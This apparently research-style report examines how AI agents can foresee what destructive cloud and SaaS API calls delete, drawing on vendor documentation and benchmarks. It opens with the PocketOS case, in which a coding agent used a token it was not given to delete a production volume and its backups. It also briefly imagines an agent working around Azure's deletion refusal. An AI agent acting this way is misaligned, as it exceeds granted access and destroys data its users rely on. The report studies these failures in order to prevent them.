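An agent that had read the right two pages would have had good reason to expect to lose both the data and the backups. In the first, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, Railway says of the delete call, "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." A Railway employee quoted this wording to another customer that month, so it was there before the incident.

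Railway doesn't mention the backups in that warning. Further down the page, it lists separate calls to delete a backup and to "lock" one, and it describes the lock only as preventing a backup from expiring. An agent could still conclude from these calls that backups outlast the volume until someone deletes them, or that a locked backup is safe.

The warning about backups is on the second page, in a list of caveats at the end: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Crane quoted it in his post the day after the deletion, so it was there at the time. A customer called tlonny had raised the problem on Railway's forum long before the PocketOS case, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. But "wiping" can mean emptying a volume without deleting it, so an agent would have had to infer that the warning also covered deletion.

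Other Railway pages were more reassuring. Before the incident, Abdelwahab told customers in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that they had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion. This was true of deletions made in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. But the sample code further down the page shows that Railway deleted a volume immediately if the request didn't ask for a delay or lacked certain details. An agent that read only the opening would have expected a recovery period that the API didn't provide.

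*Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a similar loss eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. The customer reported using the same API call to delete one of two conflicting volumes and choosing the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes permanently and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, but didn't mention disaster backups. Railway did recover PocketOS's data, after a post that millions of people saw, but an agent can't assume that a customer can rely on an undocumented backup of this kind.

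Even both warnings together might not have stopped the agent. If it really thought the volume was a disposable staging one, losing the backups as well wouldn't have seemed important. The agent couldn't have learned from any documentation page what that particular volume contained. But on its API page, Railway distinguishes between a volume and a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment. The delete call takes the volume's ID, so an agent had reason to doubt that the call would affect only staging.

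### Competing diagnoses

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and considers Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they affect all its customers. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that used a token with full permissions to call a "legacy endpoint" without Railway's usual delay. These diagnoses imply different remedies, some of which would have prevented the deletion, while others would only have reduced the damage.

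| If this had been different | Likely result on 24 April |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the credential mismatch and waits | no deletion |
| The token can only manage domains | Railway refuses the call |
| A person must approve the call outside the agent's session | no deletion, if that person checks the volume |
| The API has the dashboard's 48-hour delay, for backups too | an outage until someone undoes the deletion, with no lasting loss |
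| PocketOS keeps daily backups away from the volume | an outage, and the loss of up to a day's data |

The case for blaming the agent is that it used a token nobody had given it to do something nobody had requested. PocketOS had already given it safety rules, though better instructions might have helped. Crane argues that safety rules are only advice to a model, and that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits. He also cites Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands, but doesn't say whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask for approval before running a command.

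Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. This is wrong about environments, since Railway's *Public API* describes several narrower types of token, including one for a single environment in a project. Abdelwahab says the PocketOS token was the broadest type, which covers the whole account. But Railway doesn't describe a token that can only manage domains. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. A token limited to staging should have been safer.

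A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent couldn't complete it alone. Crane suggests options including typing the volume's name, which an agent could easily do, and approval by text message or email, which would be harder unless the agent could read the messages. Cooper described the endpoint as "legacy", but an agent would have had little reason to treat it that way, because Railway documented the call as its ordinary method for deleting a volume.

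The 48-hour delay would probably have given Crane enough time to undo the deletion, since he says he contacted Railway within ten minutes. Separate backups would have taken longer to restore, but they would also have protected PocketOS if nobody had noticed the deletion for a week.

### What Railway changed

According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026), deleting a volume through the API now starts the same 48-hour recovery period as deleting it in the dashboard. Abdelwahab says that Railway also delays deleting the backups and will make each token's level of access clearer.

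His claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" goes too far. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the 48-hour recovery period ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, 16 hours before staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. Wiping a volume also seems to fall outside the new protection. In *Production Data Loss*, a customer called muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in May after replacing a database volume. The reply on Railway's forum offered the 48-hour period only if the customer had deleted the volume instead of wiping it.

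Railway also promotes "Guardrails", which let administrators disable certain actions for other members of a team. When Abdelwahab described them after the incident, they covered only two ways of making a service publicly reachable, so they would not have stopped a deletion. He recommends that agents connect through Railway's Model Context Protocol server, where tokens are short-lived and the user chooses which projects the agent can reach. This would make an agent less likely to find a powerful token in a file. But an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call, so his claim that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" doesn't follow.

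In August 2026, after the change, the API page still described the deletion as permanent, so an agent reading it would have overestimated the danger. In April, the 48-hour promise could have led an agent to underestimate it. The response to the call doesn't show whether the deletion is permanent either. In August, a customer called meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API returned "true" but the volume was still there. The customer took this for a fault, although the recovery period would explain it. An agent could make the same mistake and look for another way to delete the volume.

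Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now says more directly that volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume. It recommends exporting the database regularly and storing the exports offsite, and says that only these exports survive the deletion of a volume or project. The guide also says that exports in a separate Railway storage bucket survive anything that happens to the project. But it tells the customer to create that bucket "in your project" and doesn't explain how the bucket would survive the project's deletion. Storing the exports outside Railway, which the guide also allows, avoids this uncertainty.

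### Backups on other platforms

According to Google Cloud's *About backups*, its storage service NetApp Volumes keeps backups in "backup vaults" independent of the volume, and a customer who loses or deletes the volume can restore them to a new one. An agent that deleted a volume there, as happened at PocketOS, would cause an outage, but the same call wouldn't remove the backups.

AWS offers a Recycle Bin for deleted volumes in EBS, its virtual disk service. *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* gives an example of a volume that enters the bin on 1 December and leaves it on 8 December. A program can list the volumes in the bin with both times, so an agent could tell the company how long it has to recover one. Railway's "true" response includes no such deadline. But the AWS list covers only volumes already in the bin, so an agent can't use it to check beforehand whether the volume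 it is about to delete will go there.

Azure won't delete a resource group that still holds backup data, which makes it harder to lose resources and their backups in one call. But an agent that treated the refusal as an obstacle to work around could delete the backups first and then the group.

Storing a backup separately does not protect it if the deleted container holds both the backup and the original data. A NetApp vault survives the deletion of a volume, but shutting down a Google Cloud project that contains both should affect both. An agent that finds a backup therefore also needs to find out which container holds it.

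## What vendor documentation can and cannot establish

Before an agent deletes anything, it can read the vendor's documentation for the call, which most vendors split between two kinds of page. A reference page describes a single API method, with its address, parameters and response. A guide page explains a task in prose, usually for an administrator who will do it on a website. An agent working through an API needs the reference page to write the request and may see no reason to open the guide.

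### Reference pages beside guide pages

The table compares guides with reference pages for five deletions. The guides are Google Cloud's page on deleting and restoring projects, Google's *Delete or remove a user from your organization*, Microsoft's page for administrators on deleting a user, Salesforce's *Deleting Records* and GitHub's *Deleting a repository*. Salesforce has two reference pages because programs can reach it through two APIs. *Delete Records Using sObject Rows* covers the REST API, and *delete()* covers the SOAP API.

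| Deletion and page | Contained resources | Exceptions | Recovery period | Effects on other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud project, reference | none named | none | none | none |
| Google Cloud project, guide | "all its resources" | two services that delete data early | 30 days | none, except who gets an email |
| Workspace user, reference | none named | none | none | none |
| Workspace user, guide | a long list | a list of what survives | 20 days | shared files and calendars |
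| Microsoft 365 user, reference | mailbox, licences, group memberships | none | 30 days | none |
| Microsoft 365 user, guide | mailbox, OneDrive | shared mailboxes, email forwarding | 30 days, longer for OneDrive | loss of access to shared files |
| Salesforce record, REST reference | none named | none | none | none |
| Salesforce record, SOAP reference | "children", with an example | children that block the deletion | none | none |
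| Salesforce record, guide | as in the SOAP reference | as in the SOAP reference | 15 days | none |
| GitHub repository, reference | none named | none | none | none |
| GitHub repository, guide | forks, team permissions | public repositories keep their forks | 90 days for "some" | forks, but not whose they are |

Four of the six reference pages don't list anything that the platform deletes along with the container. Only Microsoft's reference page gives a recovery period, although all five guides do. None of the reference pages describes an effect on other people.

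The reference pages are often precise about the request itself. Salesforce explains on its REST page how a program can attach a tag from an earlier response when it deletes an account, so that the deletion goes ahead only if the tag still matches. Salesforce doesn't say whether adding a contact to the account would change the tag. GitHub lists a "Conflict" error for deleting a repository but doesn't explain what could conflict. Google Cloud has a second reference page that covers the same project deletion for automated workflows. It specifies there that a workflow waits up to 30 minutes for the operation by default and that a developer can extend this to a year, but it doesn't name any resources inside the project either.

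### Kinds of gap

Documentation can leave an agent uncertain in several ways:

- Silence: GitHub doesn't mention forks in its reference entry for deleting a repository.
- Facts split across pages: Salesforce describes the cascade on its SOAP page but not on its REST page, and gives the 15-day recovery period on neither.
- Hedged wording: GitHub says "some" deleted repositories are restorable, and explains on another page which ones.
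- Contradiction: Google Cloud's reference says a project becomes inaccessible when deletion starts "at an unspecified time", but its guide says the project becomes unusable immediately.
- Dependence on settings or licences: Microsoft lets an administrator keep a deleted user's OneDrive for anything from 30 to 3,650 days, and only some subscriptions let a company preserve the mailbox.
- Outdated versions: an older GitHub page, which searches still return, warns about the forks of private repositories but not those of internal ones.

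An agent can notice some of these gaps more easily than others. The word "some" should prompt it to ask which repositories GitHub can't restore, but nothing in GitHub's reference entry would prompt it to ask about forks. An outdated page can also look complete to an agent that hasn't seen the current one.

An agent that had read only the reference page for Google Cloud projects might send the delete request first, planning to copy the project's files before the deletion started. According to the guide, which contradicts the reference page, the project would already be unusable, and an owner would have to restore it before anyone could copy the files.

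Settings can also change after the call. Microsoft says a new OneDrive retention period applies to the next user deleted and to users already "in the process of being deleted". If an administrator cut the period from a year to 30 days, the company might have less time to recover the files of someone who left last month.

### Studies of documentation quality

Researchers found similar faults in API documentation long before agents began to read it. Uddin and Robillard surveyed 323 software professionals at IBM and identified ten common problems. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports that incompleteness and ambiguity were the most frequent problems with severe effects in that survey, and *Understanding How Programmers Can Use Annotations on Documentation* (2021) reports that incomplete information was the serious obstacle developers cited most often. The survey covered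 only IBM employees and concerned API documentation in general.

A survey like this may understate the problem of hidden deletions. A programmer who can't work out what value a parameter needs knows they are stuck. Another study, cited in *Understanding How Programmers Can Use Annotations on Documentation*, found that developers responded to documentation problems by turning to question-and-answer sites, blog posts and bug reports. An undocumented cascade doesn't leave anyone stuck, because the call succeeds and the agent moves on to its next task.

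*The Paradox of Function Header Comments* (2024), a study of the comments programmers write above sections of code, includes two survey participants' views on the limits of documentation. One objected that the survey hadn't asked about side effects, which they considered the most important thing missing from documentation. Another said API documentation can never be complete because nobody can anticipate everything its users might need. These are individual opinions, not survey results.

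*A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021) distinguishes problems with content, such as missing or ambiguous information, from problems with presentation, such as fragmentation. If an agent retrieves only one page, fragmentation has the same effect as missing information, because the agent doesn't see facts on other pages.

*Automatic Detection of Five API Documentation Smells* (2021) lists "lazy documentation" as one of five faults and notes that multiple earlier studies had also reported it. Google's Workspace reference page would probably qualify, since its whole description of the call's effect is "Deletes a user."

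Many agents see a tool description, which an independent developer may have written, instead of the vendor's reference page. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared tool descriptions with the code for 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. They counted 773 cases of side effects missing from the description, 931 of undeclared behaviour and 3,093 in which the description didn't explain what the tool returns.

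If each case is a separate server, about 7 per cent of the servers had undocumented side effects. But Wang and colleagues sometimes call the cases servers and sometimes tools, so this percentage is uncertain. They also used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to identify the problems, and human reviewers might have reached different totals.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that 24.8 per cent of the mismatches it found between descriptions and code were undeclared side effects. In the rest, the tool's function didn't match its description. The figure doesn't show what share of all tools have undeclared side effects. According to the study, a common software kit can create a tool's description from a comment in the code, so if the developer hasn't written a comment, the agent sees no description.

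Developers who want agents to choose their tools may have little incentive to describe side effects. Wang and colleagues tested how different descriptions affected a model's choice of tool. A clear account of the tool's function raised the selection rate by 11.6 percentage points, from 6.2 to 17.8 per cent. Complete information, which includes parameters, return values and side effects, raised it by only 5.9 points. They didn't test whether the model used the tools safely. A developer who added "also deletes all backups" to a description might prevent an accident without getting models to choose the tool more often.

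### The documented set and the true fan-out

Suppose an agent has found a documentation page that is correct and current. Let F be the call's true fan-out, and let D, the documented set, contain every item that is attached to this container and belongs to a type the vendor says the call deletes. D is defined by type because documentation usually describes types of resource, such as forks, and can't list individual ones, such as Priya's fork.

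| What the agent might conclude | In symbols | Does documentation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least these types go | D ⊆ F | usually |
| Nothing else goes | F ⊆ D | seldom |
| Exactly n items go | F has n members | no |

Deleting the private "orders" repository shows the difference between the first two conclusions. In its current guide, GitHub warns about forks and team permissions, so those make up D. The call also removes issues, pull requests and the wiki, which GitHub doesn't mention there, so F includes everything in D and more. If an agent read only the API reference, D would be empty, and "at least these types go" would still be true but would give the agent no information.

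Documentation can't support the third conclusion because the vendor writes the same page for all customers. In Salesforce, the rule that deleting a master record deletes its detail records applies whether a building site has 72 dependent records or none. To count the records, the agent needs an inventory, which is a query that lists what the container holds now.

How much an agent can infer from silence depends on whether the page would have mentioned a resource that the call deletes. Suppose the agent starts with a 50 per cent chance that a certain type of resource will go. It reads a thorough guide that would mention 90 per cent of the types that go and never wrongly lists one that survives. The guide doesn't mention this type. The chance that the type will go is now:

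(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/11, or about 9 per cent

A reference page that never names contained resources gives no evidence about whether a type survives, so reading it leaves the chance of deletion at 50 per cent. Even the thorough guide leaves considerable uncertainty if the container holds ten types that it doesn't mention. If each type independently has a 1 in 11 chance of being deleted, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − (10/11)¹⁰, or about 61 per cent. The percentages are invented, but they show how small uncertainties about individual types can add up to a large one about the whole container.

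Reading more pages makes D larger, but pages from the same vendor often have the same omissions. Google Cloud's two reference pages for deleting a project share whole sentences, and neither names any of the resources a project contains. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* suggests that tools on the same server may have similar problems because their developers use the same habits and templates for all of them. A second page from the same vendor that also omits a resource is therefore weak evidence that the resource will survive.

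A vendor can remove the uncertainty about a particular type of resource by saying that it survives a deletion. GitHub says that deleting a fork doesn't delete the upstream repository and that deleting a public repository doesn't delete any of its forks. An agent can rely on these statements if they are current and apply to the right edition, but they don't cover what happens to the repository's wiki.

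The first conclusion can also be wrong if the page is outdated or omits an exception. The agent would then expect to lose something that survives, which could lead it to ask an unnecessary question but wouldn't lead it to delete something by mistake.

### A page that claims to cover everything

Google comes close to claiming that its guide to deleting a Workspace user is exhaustive. Under "What is deleted", it lists "Google Workspace data and all assets associated with the account, including" Gmail messages, Drive files the user owns and several other types of data. A separate list covers what Google keeps. If "all" were literally true, an agent could assume that Google deletes everything associated with the account.

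But under "What is deleted", Google also says that Google Cloud projects can become orphaned, which means they survive. Elsewhere on the page, it says that if a brand account has another owner, the account's assets pass to that owner automatically. So Google doesn't delete every asset associated with the account.

The word "including" also leaves the list open. Suppose the user has set up a script that emails stock figures to the warehouse every Monday. Scripts are on neither list. An agent could reasonably assume that the script is "associated with the account" and will stop, but it can't be sure. The agent can still use the wording as a reason to assume that an item will be deleted unless Google says otherwise.

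Even a perfect list of the account's assets might not include everything that deleting the account removes. If the company has set Google to cancel a deleted user's meetings, the meetings also disappear from colleagues' calendars. Google explains this on a different page.

Google Cloud's guide makes a stronger statement about projects: after 30 days, "the project and all its resources are permanently deleted". This is easier to apply because each resource has exactly one parent, so it is clear which ones belong to the project. An agent can conclude that everything inside the project will be deleted, including types of resource the guide doesn't name. It can't rule out effects outside the project, such as breaking a program elsewhere that uses one of the project's service accounts.

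### A reading procedure

An agent can allow for these gaps by reading the documentation in a fixed order:

1. Find the reference page for the exact call and the guide page for the same task. Follow any links about restoring what the call deletes.
2. Check which product, edition and version each page covers, and when the vendor last updated it.
3. List every type of resource that the pages mention. Add any other types that the platform offers and the container could hold.
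4. Assign each type one of the five fates (deleted, blocks the deletion, detached and kept, transferred, or left without an owner), or mark it "unknown".
5. Note the recovery period for each type and who can restore it.
6. Treat every unknown type as deleted, with no recovery period.

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete the Microsoft 365 account of Daniel, a sales assistant who has left. The agent plans to use Microsoft Graph, so it finds the reference page and then the administrators' guide. Its search also returns an April 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Delete a user*, which mentions only "user resources". The agent discards this copy because the current version names the mailbox and licence assignments.

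The two current pages mention most of the types in the table. The agent adds flows and forms, which Daniel could have created with other Microsoft tools.

| What the account may have | Evidence | Fate | Recovery period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | reference and guide | deleted | 30 days |
| Licences and group memberships | reference | deleted | 30 days |
| OneDrive files | guide | deleted | 30 days by default, then 93 in the recycle bin |
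| Files in SharePoint | guide | detached and kept | not needed |
| Copies on Daniel's own computer | guide | detached and kept | not needed |
| Email forwarding | guide | may block the deletion | not applicable |
| Automated flows and forms | neither | unknown, so treated as deleted | none |

An agent that read only the reference page would have missed OneDrive. It would also have missed Microsoft's warning that a company can't wipe files that a deleted user has downloaded to a personal computer. If the company wants to delete Daniel's account to protect its price lists, the agent should report that he may still have copies.

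The guide also explains a misleading error. An administrator who tries to delete an account that has email forwarding, or that the company has converted to a shared mailbox, may see a message like "User cannot be deleted. Please try again later." An agent that followed that message would keep trying, but Microsoft says not to delete such an account because forwarding and shared mailboxes still need it. Microsoft doesn't say whether Graph returns the same error, so the agent should check for forwarding before it makes the call.

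Microsoft's guide is less clear about what happens to a mailbox that passes to a colleague. It says that giving someone else access to a deleted user's email converts the mailbox to a shared one, but also that a shared mailbox still needs the account. An agent can't tell from this whether Microsoft keeps Daniel's account in some form. If a colleague needs his email, the agent should ask an administrator how to keep the mailbox before deleting anything.

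The guide also gives two deadlines for Daniel's files. Near the top, Microsoft says the company has 30 days before the user's data is permanently deleted, but that doesn't include the time the OneDrive spends in the recycle bin. The agent should plan around the 30-day deadline.

After following the procedure, the agent has one specific question left to ask the sales team, which is whether anyone relies on a flow or form that Daniel set up. A colleague who gets an automated sales report every week can answer that, but would probably find it harder to give a useful answer to "Are you sure you want to delete this user?"

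### Routine work

An agent following this procedure can still delete things, even though almost every page leaves unknown what happens to at least one type of resource. The agent treats that resource as deleted and decides whether the deletion would still be acceptable if the resource were lost.

The decision depends on the likely cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that someone needs the resource, s the chance that the company notices and restores it in time, d the cost of being without it until then, and L the cost of losing it permanently. The expected cost is:

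p × (s × d + (1 − s) × L)

Suppose answering a question from the agent costs $20 of someone's time, and the answer would prevent the loss. The figures in the table are invented.

| Resource | p | s | d | L | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test project that the agent made this morning | 0.1% | 0 | – | $500 | $0.50 | delete |
| Daniel's OneDrive files | 2% | 95% | $200 | $5,000 | $8.80 | no need to ask |
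| Daniel's flows, fate unknown | 2% | 0 | – | $5,000 | $100 | ask |
| A payroll manager's OneDrive files | 50% | 95% | $2,000 | $50,000 | $2,200 | ask |

The agent can delete its own test project without asking anyone, even though it assumes nothing can be recovered. It knows what it put there, and the project is too new for anyone else to depend on it.

Without the recovery period, the expected cost of deleting Daniel's files would be $100, the same as for his flows. Even with it, the agent still needs to ask about the flows, because a single call deletes the whole account. For the payroll manager, the agent should ask even about files with a documented recovery period, because people probably need them and a permanent loss would be expensive.

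A recovery period should lower the agent's estimate of the harm only if it applies to the particular resource and someone is likely to use it in time. GitHub, for example, allows 90 days to restore a deleted repository, but not if the repository's fork network still contains other repositories.

The agent can sometimes avoid the decision by choosing a reversible action, such as suspending a Google Workspace user, though suspension may not free the licence.

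The agent also doesn't have to repeat the whole procedure for every routine deletion. A company that removes 50 leavers a year can find out once what Microsoft does with leavers' flows and record the answer for the agent to reuse. The record should include the date, because vendors change their rules. The agent still needs to check which flows each leaver has.

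## Experiments on whether language models can predict hidden effects

An agent that has read the documentation still has to work out what a call will do in a particular company's system. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models can do this. Most of their tests involve creating and updating records, so they give only indirect evidence about deletions, though an update, like a deletion, can set off a chain of changes that the caller never sees.

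### Agents in a system with hidden workflows

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT support, equipment and staff requests. The agents couldn't see any of the system's over 4,000 business rules (small programs that run when a record changes) or its 55 workflows, which carry out longer processes.

In one example, an agent assigns two laptops or similar assets to an employee. The first assignment gives the employee more than three assets, so a workflow lowers their security clearance by one level. This triggers a second workflow, which takes away any assets that require a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent sees two successful calls, even though the system has removed equipment the employee already had.

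The benchmark has 234 tasks of four kinds. In 50 of them, the agent must carry out a series of actions, 13 on average, without breaking a stated constraint, such as a limit on how many open incidents one person can have. Gupta and colleagues ran these tasks under two conditions. In the first, the agent saw only the response to each tool call. In the second, it also saw a log of the resulting database changes, including those made by hidden workflows.

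| Model | Completed, responses only | Completed without breaking a constraint, responses only | Completed, with log | Completed without breaking a constraint, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With responses only, GPT-5.1 completed 11 of the 50 tasks but broke a constraint in 10 of those 11. Every model did better with the log, but the best result was still only 15 of 50 tasks completed without breaking a constraint. The 50 tasks are five variations on each of ten templates, so the effective sample is smaller than 50.

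The agent receives the log after the change has happened, so these results don't measure prediction. After an update, an agent could use the log to notice a problem and reverse it, but Gupta and colleagues found that agents generally didn't try. After a deletion, the log would help only if somebody could still restore what was lost. Companies may also be reluctant to give agents such logs, which often require extra permissions. Reading them raised GPT-5.1's cost per task from $0.14 to $0.41.

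### Scoring a prediction

Another 67 tasks did test prediction. The model received a sequence of one to five actions and had to write the log they would produce. Its prompt described the tables and tools and gave some worked examples, but left out the business rules and workflows.

The score is the overlap between the predicted changes P and the actual changes A:

score = |P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|

A predicted change counts as correct only if the table, column, old value and new value all match. Missed changes and false predictions both lower the score.

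The appendix to *World of Workflows* includes one update that produced 88 logged changes in four tables, which held incidents, response deadlines, measurements, and a breakdown of the time each team had spent. Of these changes, 78 created new entries, 10 modified existing ones and none deleted anything. A model that correctly predicted all 10 modifications and nothing else would score 10/88, or about 11 per cent. If it also predicted 10 changes that didn't happen, it would score 10/98, or about 10 per cent.

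GPT-5.1 averaged 18 per cent on this test, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22 per cent. For a single action, the three scored between 22 and 32 per cent, but none ever predicted the whole log correctly. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 usually predicted far too few changes.

This score would be a poor guide to the safety of deletions. The construction company's building site, for example, has 72 dependent records in Salesforce. A model that named 36 of them and nothing else would score 36/72, or 50 per cent. A model that named all 72, along with 72 records that would survive, would score 72/144, also 50 per cent. The second model would lead the agent to ask some unnecessary questions, while the first would let it delete 36 records without warning. A test of deletions should therefore report false alarms separately from the share of lost items that the model predicted.

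The models' low scores could reflect missing information, weak reasoning or strict marking, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The models had no description of the rules, and they couldn't deduce by reasoning that this company lowers an employee's clearance after a fourth asset. The marking also required exact matches, which penalized small differences in format, such as "0" instead of "False". The failures therefore don't prove, as Gupta and colleagues say they do, that models guess from general knowledge instead of simulating the system.

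### The same kind of task with the rules supplied

A later experiment, in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026), separates missing information from weak reasoning. The researchers built a benchmark called CascadeBench on live ServiceNow systems, using invented tables and rules that a model couldn't have memorized in training. For each test, they triggered a chain of three to seven business rules and recorded the changes in the platform's log.

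The models predicted those changes under three conditions. In one, the prompt contained the relevant rules, and in another it didn't. In the third, the prompt also left out the rules, but the model could make up to 15 queries to the live system to look them up before predicting. The table gives the overlap scores.

| Model | Without the rules | Looking up the rules | With the rules in the prompt |
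|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 32% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 30% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 31% | 41% |

Supplying the rules roughly quadrupled the scores, so missing information explains much of the failure. But even with all the information it needed, the best of these models scored only 42 per cent. The models were better at predicting where changes would happen than what the new values would be. When Nair and colleagues checked only the table and field, the scores with the rules rose to between 58 and 62 per cent.

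The results most relevant to deletions concern changes that spread from one table to another. Without the rules, the models scored 56 to 58 per cent on effects that followed from a table's own definition, such as default values. On cascades into other tables, Opus 4.6 scored 4 per cent and the other three models scored zero. With the rules, all four scored between 64 and 69 per cent. These figures come from only 37 test cases, and the scoring ignored the values.

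Nair and colleagues examined two cases to see what goes wrong when a model has all the rules. In one, an update marked a supplier's invoice as fully matched, which set off six rules affecting orders, approvals and payments. The model predicted 22 changes, 15 of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 44 that happened. Across the two cases, it correctly predicted 75 to 85 per cent of the changes made by the first two rules, but 4 to 11 per cent of those made by later rules.

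The model also tended to assume that a rule affects one record per table, even when the rule's code repeated a step for every matching record. A model that made this mistake with the building site might predict the loss of one inspection and one defect instead of 12 and 60. It might do better with Salesforce, because Salesforce applies the same simple rule at each level of a master-detail chain, while each rule in CascadeBench does something different. Two cases are too few to show how common these mistakes are.

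After training on past changes, Google's open model Gemma 4 scored 92 per cent on test cases like those it had learned from, but about 41 per cent on CascadeBench's unfamiliar tables and rules. A company that trains an agent on its own ServiceNow system therefore can't assume the agent will predict equally well after an administrator changes the rules.

Nair and colleagues also reran the prediction test from *World of Workflows* with newer models. Opus 4.6 scored about 40 per cent for a single action, compared with 32 per cent for the best model in the original study. Part of the gain may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test, since Sonnet 4.5 scored 36 per cent in the rerun and 31 per cent in the original. Over five actions, Opus 4.6 scored 11 per cent, or 20 per cent if it could look up the rules. Stronger models have appeared since, so current agents may do better.

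Most of the researchers work for ServiceNow, and they tested only its platform. Their agent could also read the relevant rules, which many companies restrict access to. These rules were the program code for one particular system, whereas a vendor's manual explains how business rules work in general and doesn't list the ones a customer has written.

### Emulators built from vendor documentation

Cloud emulators offer another way to test what a model can learn from documentation. An emulator is a program that imitates a cloud platform's API so engineers can test their software without renting real machines. If a test program sends a request to create a virtual machine, the emulator records that the machine exists and returns a realistic response.

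Engineers usually write emulators by hand from the vendor's documentation, and struggle to keep up. In *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) examined Moto, a popular AWS emulator. Moto covered 236 of 731 calls (about 32 per cent) across four AWS services. For AWS's network firewall, it covered only 5 of 45 calls, and could create a firewall but not delete one.

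Even a call that an emulator covers can behave wrongly. On AWS, the DeleteVpc call refuses to delete a virtual network that contains an internet gateway and returns a "DependencyViolation" error. In the emulator, the same call succeeds. An agent that practised there could learn that it doesn't need to remove the gateway first. That mistake would be harmless, because the real AWS would refuse the call. An emulator that refuses a deletion the real platform accepts would be more dangerous.

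Bhatnagar and colleagues propose that a language model should build the emulator from the documentation. The model doesn't write ordinary code straight away. It first describes each type of resource as a state machine, which is a list of the states the resource can be in and the calls that move it from one to another. Their example is a public internet address:

1. The documentation says that an address can't be deleted while it is attached to a network interface.
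2. The model adds a field to the address that records the attached interface, if there is one.
3. It adds a check to the delete call, which fails unless that field is empty.
4. A separate program runs the description and responds to calls.

The plan also includes an "alignment" stage, which sends the same calls to the emulator and the real cloud, compares the responses and corrects the differences. This matters because a description that matches the documentation can still be wrong about the platform.

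The published results come from an early prototype without alignment. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared its responses with those of AWS for 12 sequences of calls, of which four created resources, four changed them and four tested unusual cases. The prototype matched AWS in 11 sequences, failing only on one of the unusual cases. When they asked the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write emulator code directly from the documentation, that code matched AWS in only 3. The code also let a caller delete a virtual network without checking for gateways, the same error that the hand-built emulator made.

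The gap between 11 and 3 suggests that a model makes better use of documentation if it has to write down states and conditions before it writes code. But twelve sequences are too few for a reliable error rate, and Bhatnagar and colleagues don't say how many included a deletion. They report "significant improvements" from alignment and comparable accuracy on Azure, but give no figures for either.

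Bhatnagar and colleagues assume that vendors describe their services in great detail, because customers need to know how to use them. This is more plausible for a call's inputs and errors than for its fan-out, which reference pages often omit. Where the documentation is incomplete, Bhatnagar and colleagues rely entirely on alignment, and they don't claim that it will find every difference.

### The rule about children

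As an example of a correctness rule to check, Bhatnagar and colleagues propose that "resource deletion must ensure that all children have been reclaimed". This rule doesn't fit many of the deletions an agent might make. It does fit an AWS virtual network, where the caller has to remove the gateway first, and a Google Cloud folder, which must not contain any active projects when it is deleted.

But Google Cloud accepts a request to shut down a project that contains virtual machines and files. An emulator that applied the rule as a condition for the call would refuse the request until the project was empty. An agent trained on that emulator could learn to send the request as a harmless check for whether a project is empty. On the real platform, the same request would shut the project down. Azure resource groups, private GitHub repositories and Salesforce master records would cause the same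 problem.

The rule could also mean that the delete call removes the children before it finishes. That would fit a Salesforce master record, but not a Google Cloud project, whose contents mostly remain recoverable for 30 days after Google accepts the request.

The proposed method could probably be adapted to describe a cascade, because one resource's state machine can trigger a change in another. For example, a project's delete call could suspend each resource inside the project. But the published grammar has no explicit way to represent elapsed time, so it would have to be extended to show that storage may disappear after 7 days and most other things after 30. Researchers could quickly confirm through alignment that Google accepts the request, but they would have to wait a month to observe the permanent deletion.

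Project Vera's *No More Manual Mocks* (2026) suggests using learned emulators as a "Cloud Gym" where AI agents could practise managing infrastructure. The emulators' errors would then matter more, because agents would learn them along with the correct behaviour.

### Real deletions, but no predictions

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) studied agents that deleted real data in test databases, which is closer to this report's subject. They gave six small open models tasks with a hidden danger and ran 9,468 trials on nine database systems. In one task, they told the agent to tidy up the production data by removing everything except five named tables, but the list left out a backup copy of the orders.

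After each trial, a program checked which protected records were missing and whether the database's recovery features could restore them. With standard database settings, agents permanently lost records in none of the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and in 15 per cent of trials on MySQL and SQLite, the highest rate. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent lost only the backup copy. The models were much smaller than those in the other studies, so these rates may not apply to leading agents.

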